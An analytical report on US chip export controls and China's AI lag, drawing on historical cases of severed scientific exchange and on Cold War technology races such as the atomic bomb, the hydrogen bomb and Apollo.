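Two cases account for nearly nine tenths of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse three people connected with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to ship $2.5 billion of servers to Chinese customers in 2024 and 2025, according to the think tank FDD (2026). The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that Bloomberg reported had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's data centres found the equivalent of about 86,000. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit trade, estimates that the company imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. Megaspeed also rents chips in South-East Asia to Chinese companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

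Trade statistics also contain signs of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. After Washington threatened to restrict Malaysia's supply of chips, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Smugglers may have moved to other countries, so total smuggling probably fell by less.

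The biggest known leak in the export controls was a manufacturing order. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), TSMC made about 3 million *dies*, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations, for a Chinese company acting for Huawei. RAND contrasts this with the smuggling cases known at the time, which typically involved tens of thousands of chips.

### Renting chips abroad

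Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that Nvidia was forbidden to sell them. ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and Tencent rents from Oracle, but most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. 80,000 Hours says renting is China's biggest channel for American compute, but gives no total.

In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). According to 80,000 Hours, four engineers each carried 15 drives in a suitcase, and they had rented about 300 servers. Sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model in Malaysia and bring it home, so only the model file had to enter China. At the usual eight chips per server, they had rented about 2,400 chips, well above the new limit.

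### What Huawei can make

Epoch expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its most powerful does about half as much arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations also estimated 4% for 2026, using assumptions about Huawei's production that it considered very aggressive.

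Memory limits Huawei's chip output more than anything else. By Epoch's estimate, half of its 2026 chips use memory slower than high-bandwidth memory (HBM), about a third use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and only 16% use Chinese HBM. Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China makes for it in 2028, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's.

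These comparisons use the chips' theoretical speed. Huawei's immature software makes its chips slower in practice, but their lower price partly compensates. For the same money, a buyer of Huawei chips gets less than a third of the arithmetic but about the same speed of memory access, which often matters more when a model is answering users. Training is harder. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025), though Meituan has since trained a large model entirely on Chinese chips. China's plentiful electricity helps it run inefficient chips, but Qian argues that electricity cannot make up for missing chips and memory.

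Critics of the controls say they have given Huawei a protected market. Huawei expects to earn $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that opposes selling China better Nvidia chips, replies that Huawei could not meet Chinese demand anyway, because the controls on chip-making machines limit its production. IFP also expects Beijing to reserve customers for Chinese chipmakers whatever exports Washington allows. What happened to the H200 supports that expectation. Epoch's memory figures support IFP's claim about production, and they suggest that the controls on machines and memory have limited Chinese production more than the ban on finished chips has encouraged it.

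### Have the controls failed?

China's models are still only months behind after four years of export controls, and critics conclude that the controls have failed. Defenders reply that China would have caught up without them. The lag alone doesn't show who is right, because nobody can observe how large it would have been without the controls.

80,000 Hours reports an estimate that, based on computing power alone, China should be about 13 months behind the United States in AI, twice the 6.5 months it gives for the actual lag. It also cites an IFP estimate that distillation closes about half the gap, which is like having four times as many chips. These numbers fit a rule in which each doubling of the American advantage in computing power adds 3.25 months to the lag. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, or 13 months, and a fourfold advantage is two doublings, or 6.5 months.

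If that is the rule, the result depends heavily on how one counts chips:

| American advantage in compute | Lag from compute alone | Left for distillation and other causes to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times (by owner) | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 10 times (by owner, with smuggled chips) | 11 months | 4 months |
| 7 times (by location, customs data) | 9 months | 2.5 months |
| 5 times (by location, known large systems) | 7.5 months | 1 month |

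At the lowest compute ratio, the chip shortage explains nearly the whole lag, and distillation may have contributed little. The claim that distillation closes half the gap therefore depends on a compute ratio whose origin is unclear.

The same rule gives a rough estimate of the controls' effect. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimated that Chinese companies pay about 60% more for compute because of the controls. It also reported that they spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did. Without the controls, the same budget would have bought 1.6 times as much compute, and the lag would have been about two months shorter. The lower spending adds six and a half months to the lag. On these figures, China would still have been behind without the controls, mostly because its companies spent less.

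This calculation assumes that the controls did not affect budgets. They may well have reduced them, because a company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips has less to spend money on, and investors may pay less for a stake in it. If so, two months is too low. RAND's view that the controls impose costs on China but don't form a barrier is consistent with either the two-month figure or a higher one.

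Controls also act with a delay, because Chinese companies bought large numbers of chips before each new rule. The guest on ChinaTalk argued in early 2025 that a company could still find enough chips for a competitive training run. The effect would come later, when training needed far more chips or when millions of people wanted to use the finished models. Tests of the best Chinese model would miss a shortage of chips for serving users, because they measure only how well the model performs.

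### What would settle it

A sudden change in China's supply of chips would be a better test, provided nothing else changed at the same time. H200 exports could have been such a change, but the shipments stalled. TrendForce reports an estimate that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would have advanced China's computing capacity by at least two to three years. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so three million would have more than doubled China's stock of roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents. If the lag had then shrunk within a year or so, that would have shown that the shortage of chips mattered.

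The restriction on renting is a test in the other direction. If the controls matter, the lag should grow after November 2026, most of all for the companies that rent most abroad. If Chinese companies can compensate with better methods and domestic chips, the lag should hardly change.

The first evidence comes from Z.ai, also called Zhipu, which missed its November release date for GLM-5.5. The model was to have roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4. According to The Business Times, a Reuters source partly blamed the delay on better defences against distillation and said the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Tom's Hardware attributes the missed date to reduced access to chips.

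The dates fit the Reuters account better. The Commerce Department issued the rule on 16 November, and data centres that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule can hardly have delayed a model due the same month. A chip shortage may still have contributed, because a model four times as large needs much more computing power to train. Nvidia had also told data centres earlier in November that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. So far, though, Z.ai's delay is better evidence that distillation matters than that chip controls matter.

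Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation would delay minor releases first, because distillation mostly supplies data for the later stages of training. He said losing computing power would later affect the next generation of flagship models, because computing power matters most for their long initial training.

Chinese companies also differ in how much they depend on foreign chips. Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on foreign data centres, the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. One source told Reuters that losing its foreign chips could delay Moonshot's Kimi K4 until around the middle of 2027, and that capacity inside China could not replace them. If the chip rule has a large effect, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind Z.ai and DeepSeek during 2027. If all four slow down about equally, better defences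 against distillation are more likely to be the cause.

The comparison will work only if the rule takes chips away from Moonshot. The Commerce Department will decide on licences case by case and may grant some. Moonshot has been looking for computing capacity in Europe, where the same rule applies, and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

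## What happened when scientific exchange was cut off

The new limits on distillation and rented chips are too recent to show how much Chinese developers lose when another country cuts them off. But wars and governments have cut researchers off from one another before, and economists have measured the effects.

Simply comparing researchers who have foreign partners with those who don't can't show what the partners contribute, because good researchers attract good partners. AlShebli and her co-authors ran into this problem with joint American-Chinese AI papers. A *natural experiment* offers a way round it. This is an outside event that changes conditions for some people and not others, for reasons unrelated to how good they are. Researchers then calculate:

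effect = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group

Suppose scientists who lose their foreign partners go from 10 papers a year to 11, while similar scientists who keep theirs go from 10 to 13. The first group publishes more than before, but the estimated effect of losing foreign partners is 2 fewer papers a year.

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a pandemic. It assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, so researchers check whether they were changing at the same rate before the event. Because the result is only a difference between groups, it leaves out any harm the event did to the comparison group and can't directly show how much a whole country lost.

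### Journals that arrived 500 days late

The First World War split scientists between the Allies, including Britain, France and later the United States, and the Central Powers, led by Germany. Allied scientists then boycotted their German colleagues until 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied how the split and the boycott affected research.

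Librarians at Harvard stamped every journal issue on arrival, which let the economists measure the delays. A leading German chemistry journal took 26 days to arrive before the war, about 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 in the early 1920s. Delivery of Britain's *Nature* slowed from 10 days to 27. Scientists also met far less often, holding 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 and seven between 1915 and 1918.

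Citations of recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85% relative to citations of research from home. This was probably because scientists didn't know about the newer work, not because they refused to cite it. Their citations of enemy research from before the war did not fall in the same way.

Iaria and colleagues tested whether this made scientists less productive by comparing fields that had depended more on the other side's research with fields that had depended less. They followed 8,734 university scientists in many countries from 1905 to 1930. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research were to work from the Central Powers, compared with 6% for American biologists. Their estimates imply that the biochemists' output fell by about a third relative to the biologists'. For Italian physicists, who depended on the enemy's research more than almost anyone,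 the implied loss is 55% relative to a field that used only leading research from home.

Access to a small amount of outstanding work mattered most. Scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of research from the other side lost about twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3%. The cutoff also hurt technology, as the affected scientists introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in American patents. Examples of such terms from the period include "isotope" and "magnetron".

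War disrupts research in many other ways, so the economists tested alternative explanations. The results held when they left out chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas, and when they adjusted for combat and deaths. Obituaries showed that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died in unusual numbers.

Scientists who had relied on research from allied countries also seem to have lost output, about half as much as those who had relied on enemy research. For the top 1% of research, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but it is clear in some other comparisons. Allied journals arrived only weeks late, so the delay may not explain the whole decline.

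By 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as quickly as before the war, but the scientists affected by the cutoff had still not recovered their relative position in 1930.

### Scientists who fled, and scientists who arrived

In 1933 Germany's Nazi government began dismissing Jewish academics from its universities. Fabian Waldinger, who co-wrote the First World War study, had earlier used these dismissals to study what universities lose when they lose scientists. According to Iaria and colleagues' summary of his work, leading scientists train doctoral students and attract other good scientists, and people matter more for scientific output than buildings and equipment. But losing a leading scientist did not seem to make colleagues in the same department less productive. This suggests that universities mainly lost the dismissed scientists themselves and the people they would have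 trained or attracted.

Other countries could gain from the scientists Germany lost. About 2,400 Jewish academics had fled by 1944, according to a review of *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014). The paper compared American inventors' patents in the émigré chemists' research fields with their patents in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields.

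Émigrés might have ended up in fields that were already about to grow in the United States, so Moser and colleagues also based their estimate on the fields dismissed chemists had worked in before 1933. The Nazis dismissed people for their ancestry, regardless of their field's prospects in America. This method also showed a substantial increase in patenting. The émigrés had drawn new researchers into their fields, and patenting there stayed high into the 1950s, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research digest *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014). Patents are a suitable measure for chemistry but miss most of what émigré physicists did, because much of their wartime work was secret.

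A later wave of migrants had a different effect. Harvard's *After the Cold War* notes that Soviet and Western mathematicians had worked together very little before the Soviet Union collapsed. Over 1,000 Soviet mathematicians then emigrated, about 30% of them to the United States, according to NBER's 2012 summary of the main study, Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*. The study found that Americans who worked on the same subjects as the newcomers became less productive. They were more likely to move to weaker institutions or stop publishing, and they wrote fewer outstanding papers. The newcomers' own papers made up for the loss, but there was no sign that American mathematics as a whole had grown much.

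The difference probably lies in what the newcomers competed for. The number of university posts and journal pages in mathematics hardly grew, so a Soviet mathematician who got a post often took it from an American. A chemist who patents a new dye does not stop anyone else from patenting another. AI has lately been more like chemistry, because companies have been hiring and the NeurIPS conference has been accepting many more papers. But chips are scarce even in the richest laboratories, and a new researcher's experiments use chips that a colleague could have used.

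### American and Chinese scientists since 2018

In 2018 the American government began two campaigns that affected research with China. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, looked for scientists who had concealed foreign ties. About 90% of the foreign-interference cases it raised with research institutions between 2017 and October 2024 concerned China, according to AAJA Voices, a publication of Asian American journalists. The Justice Department's China Initiative ran from November 2018 to 2022. Its stated aim was to stop espionage, but many of its cases concerned researchers who had not disclosed Chinese jobs or income.

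Many American scientists withdrew from joint work without being accused of anything. In a 2021 survey, 16% of those who had recently done research involving China had ended or suspended a collaboration early, most often to distance themselves from China because of the China Initiative. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, found that joint work between the two countries in a range of important technologies peaked in 2019, though the United States remained China's largest research partner.

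Three groups of economists and political scientists have tried to measure the damage. *The impact of US-China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined American life scientists. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) examined researchers in China across the natural sciences, medicine and engineering. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) followed students and researchers in both countries. The 10% figure for Jia's study in the table comes from ABC 17 News.

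| Study | Affected group | Comparison group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | American scientists with earlier Chinese collaborators | American scientists with collaborators in other foreign countries | Citations down 10% |
| Aghion and colleagues | 23,662 researchers in China who relied on American co-authors | 17,858 researchers in China who relied on European co-authors | Papers down 1%, citations down 6%, papers in top journals down 9% |
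| Flynn and colleagues | Researchers in China who cite American work | Researchers in China who cite British work | No clear difference in output |

The last two rows seem to disagree about whether researchers in China suffered because the studies looked at different links. The affected researchers in Aghion's study lost collaborators, while those in Flynn's had used American papers, which they could still read after 2018. Together, the results suggest that a country can do real harm by ending joint work, but that this does little to stop foreigners from using what it publishes.

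Flynn and colleagues did find that scientists in China cited American research less often after tensions rose, while Americans cited Chinese research as much as before. The scientists in China may have been reading less American work, but if so, this had not visibly reduced their output. Or they may have read as much as before but cited less of it.

The same study found more damage inside the United States. Ethnically Chinese researchers there became 8–11% less productive and were 10% more likely to leave. The productivity estimate is not very stable, since the study's 2024 draft put the fall at 6% at most, as Lim (2024) reported.

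Flynn and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese students also became 15% less likely to start an American doctorate, and those who graduated became 4% less likely to stay. Combining the two figures gives about 18% fewer Chinese graduates working in the United States, with about four fifths of that loss due to students who never came. This fits the Carnegie researchers' finding that most Chinese AI researchers already in America stayed, while newer ones increasingly remained in China.

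### Weaker substitutes

Aghion and colleagues found that Chinese researchers who lost American partners were as likely as the comparison group to gain a new co-author each year. But the new co-authors were less distinguished, judged by how often others had cited their work. The difference had not narrowed by 2021, when the data end, and the loss of citations was, if anything, still growing.

The estimated loss was surprisingly large, about four times the American authors' share of the papers. For a paper with four authors, one of them American, that is equivalent to losing the whole paper rather than a quarter of it. The American may have contributed something the others could not replace, or the team may have needed the American's laboratory.

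The best researchers lost the most. In the most-cited third of the affected group, citations fell by about 13%, compared with 6% in the middle third. Chinese scientists whose American partners had usually led the work as last author published 23% fewer papers in top journals, while those whose American partners had played supporting roles saw almost no decline. Iaria and colleagues found a similar pattern in a cutoff a century earlier. The most productive scientists lost far more papers than the rest, although they had also been publishing more to begin with.

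These estimates depend a good deal on method. The groups that Aghion and colleagues compared moved in parallel before 2018 only after statistical adjustment for factors such as field and earlier productivity. The researchers also acknowledge that a similar study by Li and Wang found a considerably smaller effect. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that American scientists adapted by switching research topics.

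### Who lost more

China probably lost more than the United States in total. The loss per affected researcher was similar in the two countries, according to Aghion and colleagues, but 146,000 researchers in China had worked with Americans in 2018, compared with 99,000 Americans who had worked with partners in China. About half of China's papers in top journals had an author with a present or past American affiliation, while a third of America's had one with a Chinese affiliation. AlShebli and her co-authors suggested that the United States might lose more in AI, but they compared citations of joint papers and did not study a case where collaboration had been cut off.

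China's total loss is very uncertain. The researchers in Aghion's affected group published about 355 fewer papers a year in top journals, roughly 1% of the national total. Many others also lost American partners, and if each loss did as much harm as in the affected group, the national total was about 20% lower than it would otherwise have been. This higher figure assumes that the China Initiative and related measures caused the entire decline in America's share of Chinese research, and that researchers who depended less on American partners suffered in proportion. Under either estimate, China's output of such papers kept growing and overtook America's.

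Other countries may have gained. Stanford SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?* reports that in the fields the NIH investigations affected most, both the United States and China published less in 2019 and 2020 relative to the rest of the world. Aghion and colleagues suspect that Europe gained the most.

The flight from Nazi Germany was different because the people the Nazis drove out took their skills to other countries, which gained directly from Germany's loss. By contrast, no country gains when an American professor stops answering emails from Beijing. Pressure on Chinese-born scientists in the United States can do both kinds of damage, by ending joint projects and by sending some experienced researchers to China.

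### How far this applies to AI

None of these studies gives a separate estimate for AI. Aghion and colleagues included computer science as one of 16 fields, but left it out when they compared the roles of American co-authors, because computer scientists often list authors alphabetically. They also chose their researchers by what they had published between 2008 and 2012, when many of today's Chinese AI researchers were children. AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, so a count of papers in top journals misses it.

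The technology-gap model gives a rough idea of the effect of losses this large. Suppose a break between American and Chinese researchers reduced k, the rate at which China learns from the United States, by 20%, the highest of the estimates for China. A lag of 3 months would grow to 3.75, and a lag of 6 months to 7.5. If the break also slowed American research by 5%, the 3-month lag would grow only to 3.6. Learning may not fall by the same share as papers in top journals, but the loss would have to be much larger to turn a lag of months into one of years.

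A government can hardly delay papers that authors post online the way research was delayed during the First World War. Iaria and colleagues point out that research has become easy to obtain, and that the main difficulty now is finding the best work among millions of papers. A language model that reads and sorts papers might make that easier too.

But secrecy at the leading AI companies could still hold back followers, as late journals held back scientists in the First World War. The top 1% of research mattered so much in the study of that period that followers could lose a lot even if companies withheld only a few methods. Those methods may never be published, whereas a Harvard chemist in 1917 did eventually get his German journal. However, followers today can query finished AI models, and the chemist had nothing comparable.

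This secrecy affects American universities and European companies as well as Chinese ones, unlike a boycott of one country. Visa rules, grant conditions and prosecutions do distinguish between countries, but they act mainly on universities. In Jia's study, the decline was greatest in fields with a lot of NIH funding, and pressure through grants hardly affects a company spending billions of its investors' money. DeepSeek and OpenAI also have no joint laboratory that a government could close. The fall in doctoral students may therefore be the most relevant of these results for frontier AI, because many of the people American companies will want to hire are now choosing where to study.

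Researchers could do a study of AI like the one on the First World War. Between 2020 and 2023, the leading American companies became much more secretive about how they trained their largest models. Researchers could compare teams that had built mainly on those companies' papers with teams that had built on their own work or that of others in their country, and see which fell behind afterwards.

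## The atomic bomb and other large science projects of the mid-twentieth century

During the Second World War, the United States tried much harder to keep the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, secret than any AI company does with its research today. The army put the project's main laboratory on a remote plateau in New Mexico, censored the scientists' letters and told most workers nothing about what they were making. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years and six weeks later, on 29 August 1949. The historian Gordin (2010) points out that this was the only period in which a single country could explode nuclear weapons.

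Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. British scientists had helped to build the American bomb, but Britain tested its own three years after the Soviet Union, partly because the US Congress cut off the exchange of nuclear information in 1946. China had help from Soviet engineers until 1960. *Some examples of technology timelines* counts 34 countries that have tried to get a bomb and nine that have succeeded. Many of the others gave up for political reasons, so the count is weak evidence of how hard a bomb is to build.

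American predictions of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb ranged from two years to never, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Many of the physicists who had built the American bomb expected it to take about five years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, expected it to take up to 20, partly because he thought the United States had secured nearly all the world's uranium. The Soviet test in 1949 shocked Washington, although Soviet scientists had originally promised a bomb for 1947.

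### How the Soviet Union got the bomb

In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a Stanford historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, says Soviet physicists knew a great deal about atomic bombs before any spy helped them. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of suitable uranium. They relied on a paper by Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, who had wondered whether he should publish it. Peierls used the same work to convince the British government that a bomb was possible.

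In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and concluded from this secrecy that the Americans were working on a bomb.

In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London sent Moscow a British report that a bomb was feasible. Nobody acted on it, because the German army was approaching the city and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project a year later. When its scientific leader, Igor Kurchatov, saw the report, he concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than his colleagues had thought. According to an Atomic Heritage Foundation interview, most Soviet intelligence on the Manhattan Project came from Britain for a couple of years, because the British and Americans had partly merged their programmes. Keeping the secret therefore depended on Britain as well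 as the United States.

The most useful information came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist whom Britain had sent to the New Mexico laboratory. Bomb designers first planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun, but plutonium made in a reactor gives off so many stray neutrons that the bomb would explode only weakly. The Americans discovered this in 1944 and had to find a way to squeeze a ball of plutonium with explosives instead. Fuchs told Moscow about the problem before Soviet scientists had any plutonium to test. He later described the finished bomb in detail, and the Soviets copied it for their first bomb.

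Historians are still identifying Soviet spies who worked on the Manhattan Project. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that one of them, Oscar Seborer, remained unknown for 70 years.

Holloway estimated that stolen secrets saved the Soviet Union "months or even years" (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). Kurchatov wrote that espionage let his team skip much laborious work. Two years seems a reasonable guess for the time saved on design alone, because the Soviet Union tested a lighter bomb of its own design in September 1951, about two years after it tested its copy of the American bomb. But the later bomb drew on experience with the copy, so the saving could have been larger.

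Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. Arms Control Wonk (2011) describes it as part history and part elementary physics textbook, and mentions a copy that cost 35 cents. The report explained which methods of producing plutonium and enriching uranium had worked, but left out how to compress the plutonium.

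The Soviet government had the report translated and printed for its scientists. Few of them were allowed to see what the spies had sent, and Kurchatov had to hide where some of his ideas came from, so colleagues credited him with remarkable scientific intuition. The published report could reach thousands of engineers who knew nothing about Fuchs. Its effect is hard to measure separately from that of spying, though, because Soviet leaders could also use it to check what their spies had told them.

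In May 1945, with Germany already defeated, Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more people for the Soviet bomb project's main laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's highest priority, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme, including about 200,000 in Eastern Europe, mostly mining uranium. Even without spies, the Soviet Union could learn from Hiroshima that a bomb worked, so the money would not be wasted, and that it would be vulnerable without one.

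In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough uranium. Soviet scientists had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which Kurchatov said saved a year in building their first experimental reactor. In December 1945 Groves claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. But prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany in 1946, and later in the Soviet Union itself. Uranium turned out not to be scarce once a government was willing to pay almost anything for it.

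Making plutonium was the slowest part of the Soviet bomb project. The reactor started up in June 1948 and separation of the plutonium began in February 1949, according to PBS. Soviet designers had known how the American bomb worked for about four years before they could make one. Holloway thinks they could have built a bomb without espionage, though more slowly.

### What four years of monopoly bought

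The United States used its atomic lead in war only in August 1945. According to Holloway, the bombing of Hiroshima led Stalin to bring forward his attack on Japanese forces by 48 hours, because he feared Japan would surrender before the Soviet Union could claim the territory its allies had promised it.

Some American officials hoped to use the atomic monopoly in negotiations. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, thought the bomb would put pressure on the Soviet Union. Stalin expected this and decided to make no concessions under threat. In 1946 he told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves.

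In June of that year the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, and the talks failed. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviets would have had to stop their own programme and admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs.

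It is unclear whether a better offer would have succeeded. Holloway once believed that sharing information early might have led to cooperation, but came to doubt it. He now thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb regardless, though being open with him in July 1945 might have reduced the mistrust.

In June 1948, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. The Americans and British supplied the city by air, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, three months before his first atomic test. The American monopoly did not deter him from starting the blockade. It may have deterred him from shooting down the aircraft, but he did not want a war anyway and expected the next one in 20 or 30 years. No one can know whether he would have taken more risks if the Americans had had no bomb.

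The American advantage was also smaller than it looked, because the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. PBS reports that in March 1949 its air force planned to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. An American military review that spring concluded that such an attack would do enormous damage but would not by itself force the Soviet Union to surrender.

The American lead in destructive power was largest long after the monopoly had ended. By 1953 the United States had about 1,000 bombs, but a later Russian study, which Holloway described to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, found that these would not have been enough to win a war. It found that by 1957, with perhaps 5,000 weapons and much more powerful hydrogen bombs, the United States could have turned the Soviet Union into a "radioactive desert", though by then the Soviet Union could strike back.

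Some Americans, including the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had many bombs. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion, suggests that killing millions of people would have been politically unacceptable unless it looked like self-defence. So even a large military lead can achieve little if the country that holds it is unwilling to use it. The American monopoly on the bomb probably made Americans and Western Europeans feel safer, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control of Eastern Europe or building its own bomb.

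### How long other leads lasted

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimates the lag between the United States and the Soviet Union in six strategically important technologies. He gives the dates of later entrants too:

| Technology | First country | Second country | Lag | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months | Britain, 1952 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 months | Britain, 1957 |
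| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile in service | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | Britain, 1968, with missiles bought from the United States |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | Britain, 1979 |

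Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of such projects. China's lag in AI, probably four to eight months on broad tests, is shorter than the lag for either the atomic or the hydrogen bomb and about as long as the lags for satellites and missiles. But all six of Bostrom's cases involve the United States and the Soviet Union, which were both willing to spend enormous sums. The third country usually followed years later, sometimes decades later.

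Some of these lags depend on small differences in definition, as Bostrom acknowledges. The first American in space, in May 1961, did not reach orbit. If only orbital flights count, the lag was ten months instead of one. For intercontinental missiles, the definition even affects which country came first, because the Soviet Union made its first successful long-range test flight 15 months before the United States did.

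The hydrogen bomb is the clearest example. An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light ones. In a true two-stage hydrogen bomb, an exploding atomic bomb compresses and ignites a separate supply of fusion fuel, which lets designers make the weapon much more powerful.

| What counts as a hydrogen bomb | First American test | First Soviet test | Lag |
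|---|---|---|---|
| Any test in which fusion took place | May 1951 | August 1953 | 27 months |
| A large bomb that gets some of its power from fusion | November 1952 | August 1953 | 9 months |
| A two-stage bomb | November 1952 | November 1955 | 37 months |
| A two-stage bomb dropped from an aircraft | May 1956 | November 1955 | Soviet Union first by 6 months |

The American test of November 1952, the first of a two-stage device, released the energy of about 10 million tons of TNT, but the device was a building full of refrigeration equipment that no aircraft could have carried. The Soviet bomb of 1953 was small enough to carry but only about 4% as powerful, and its layered design, by the physicist Andrei Sakharov, could not be scaled up in the same way. A government worried about immediate attack would care most about bombs an aircraft could deliver, while one judging its rival's scientific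 progress would care more about the first two-stage test.

Espionage helped the Soviet Union less with the hydrogen bomb. In 1948 Fuchs gave Moscow details of an early American design, which turned out not to work. Zeldovich's group studied that design. Sakharov's group, which had not seen it, came up with the one the Soviet Union tested in 1953. One case can't show that spying slows research, but this one does show the danger of copying a leader that has not yet solved the problem.

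American announcements had more effect. In the summer of 1949 Soviet scientists recommended building a hydrogen bomb, but Beria did nothing. After President Truman announced in early 1950 that the United States would build one, Stalin approved a full programme within a month. Soviet scientists later seem to have worked out the two-stage design themselves. In November 1955, shortly before testing it, they told their leaders that they did not know whether the Americans had had the same idea, though they guessed so from the power of American tests.

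Bostrom thinks mathematical inventions may be a closer parallel to AI, because they need no new factories. British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas behind modern encryption in the early 1970s and kept them secret. University researchers found the same ideas independently in 1976 and 1978, so the British lost their lead within a few years despite the secrecy.

### Apollo and CERN

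The Apollo programme had an unusually clear finish line. In May 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the end of the decade. Americans landed in July 1969. The Soviet Union never landed anyone on the Moon, and its Moon rocket failed on all four of its launches.

The race to the Moon was close to a winner-take-all contest for prestige, and the Soviet Union never landed a person there. Yet in the early 1970s it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Reaching the Moon first didn't help the Americans prevent this, and they ended the landings in 1972. A country can win a race and keep its lead for decades but still not dominate its rival, because what it has won is of limited use.

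The prestige of a Moon landing also depended on another country losing the race. In September 1963 Kennedy suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together, but they did not pursue the idea after his death.

Twelve countries founded CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics near Geneva, in 1954 to avoid a race among themselves and because none of them could easily afford a large particle accelerator alone. Each paid according to its national income. CERN's founding agreement ruled out military work and required the laboratory to make its results public.

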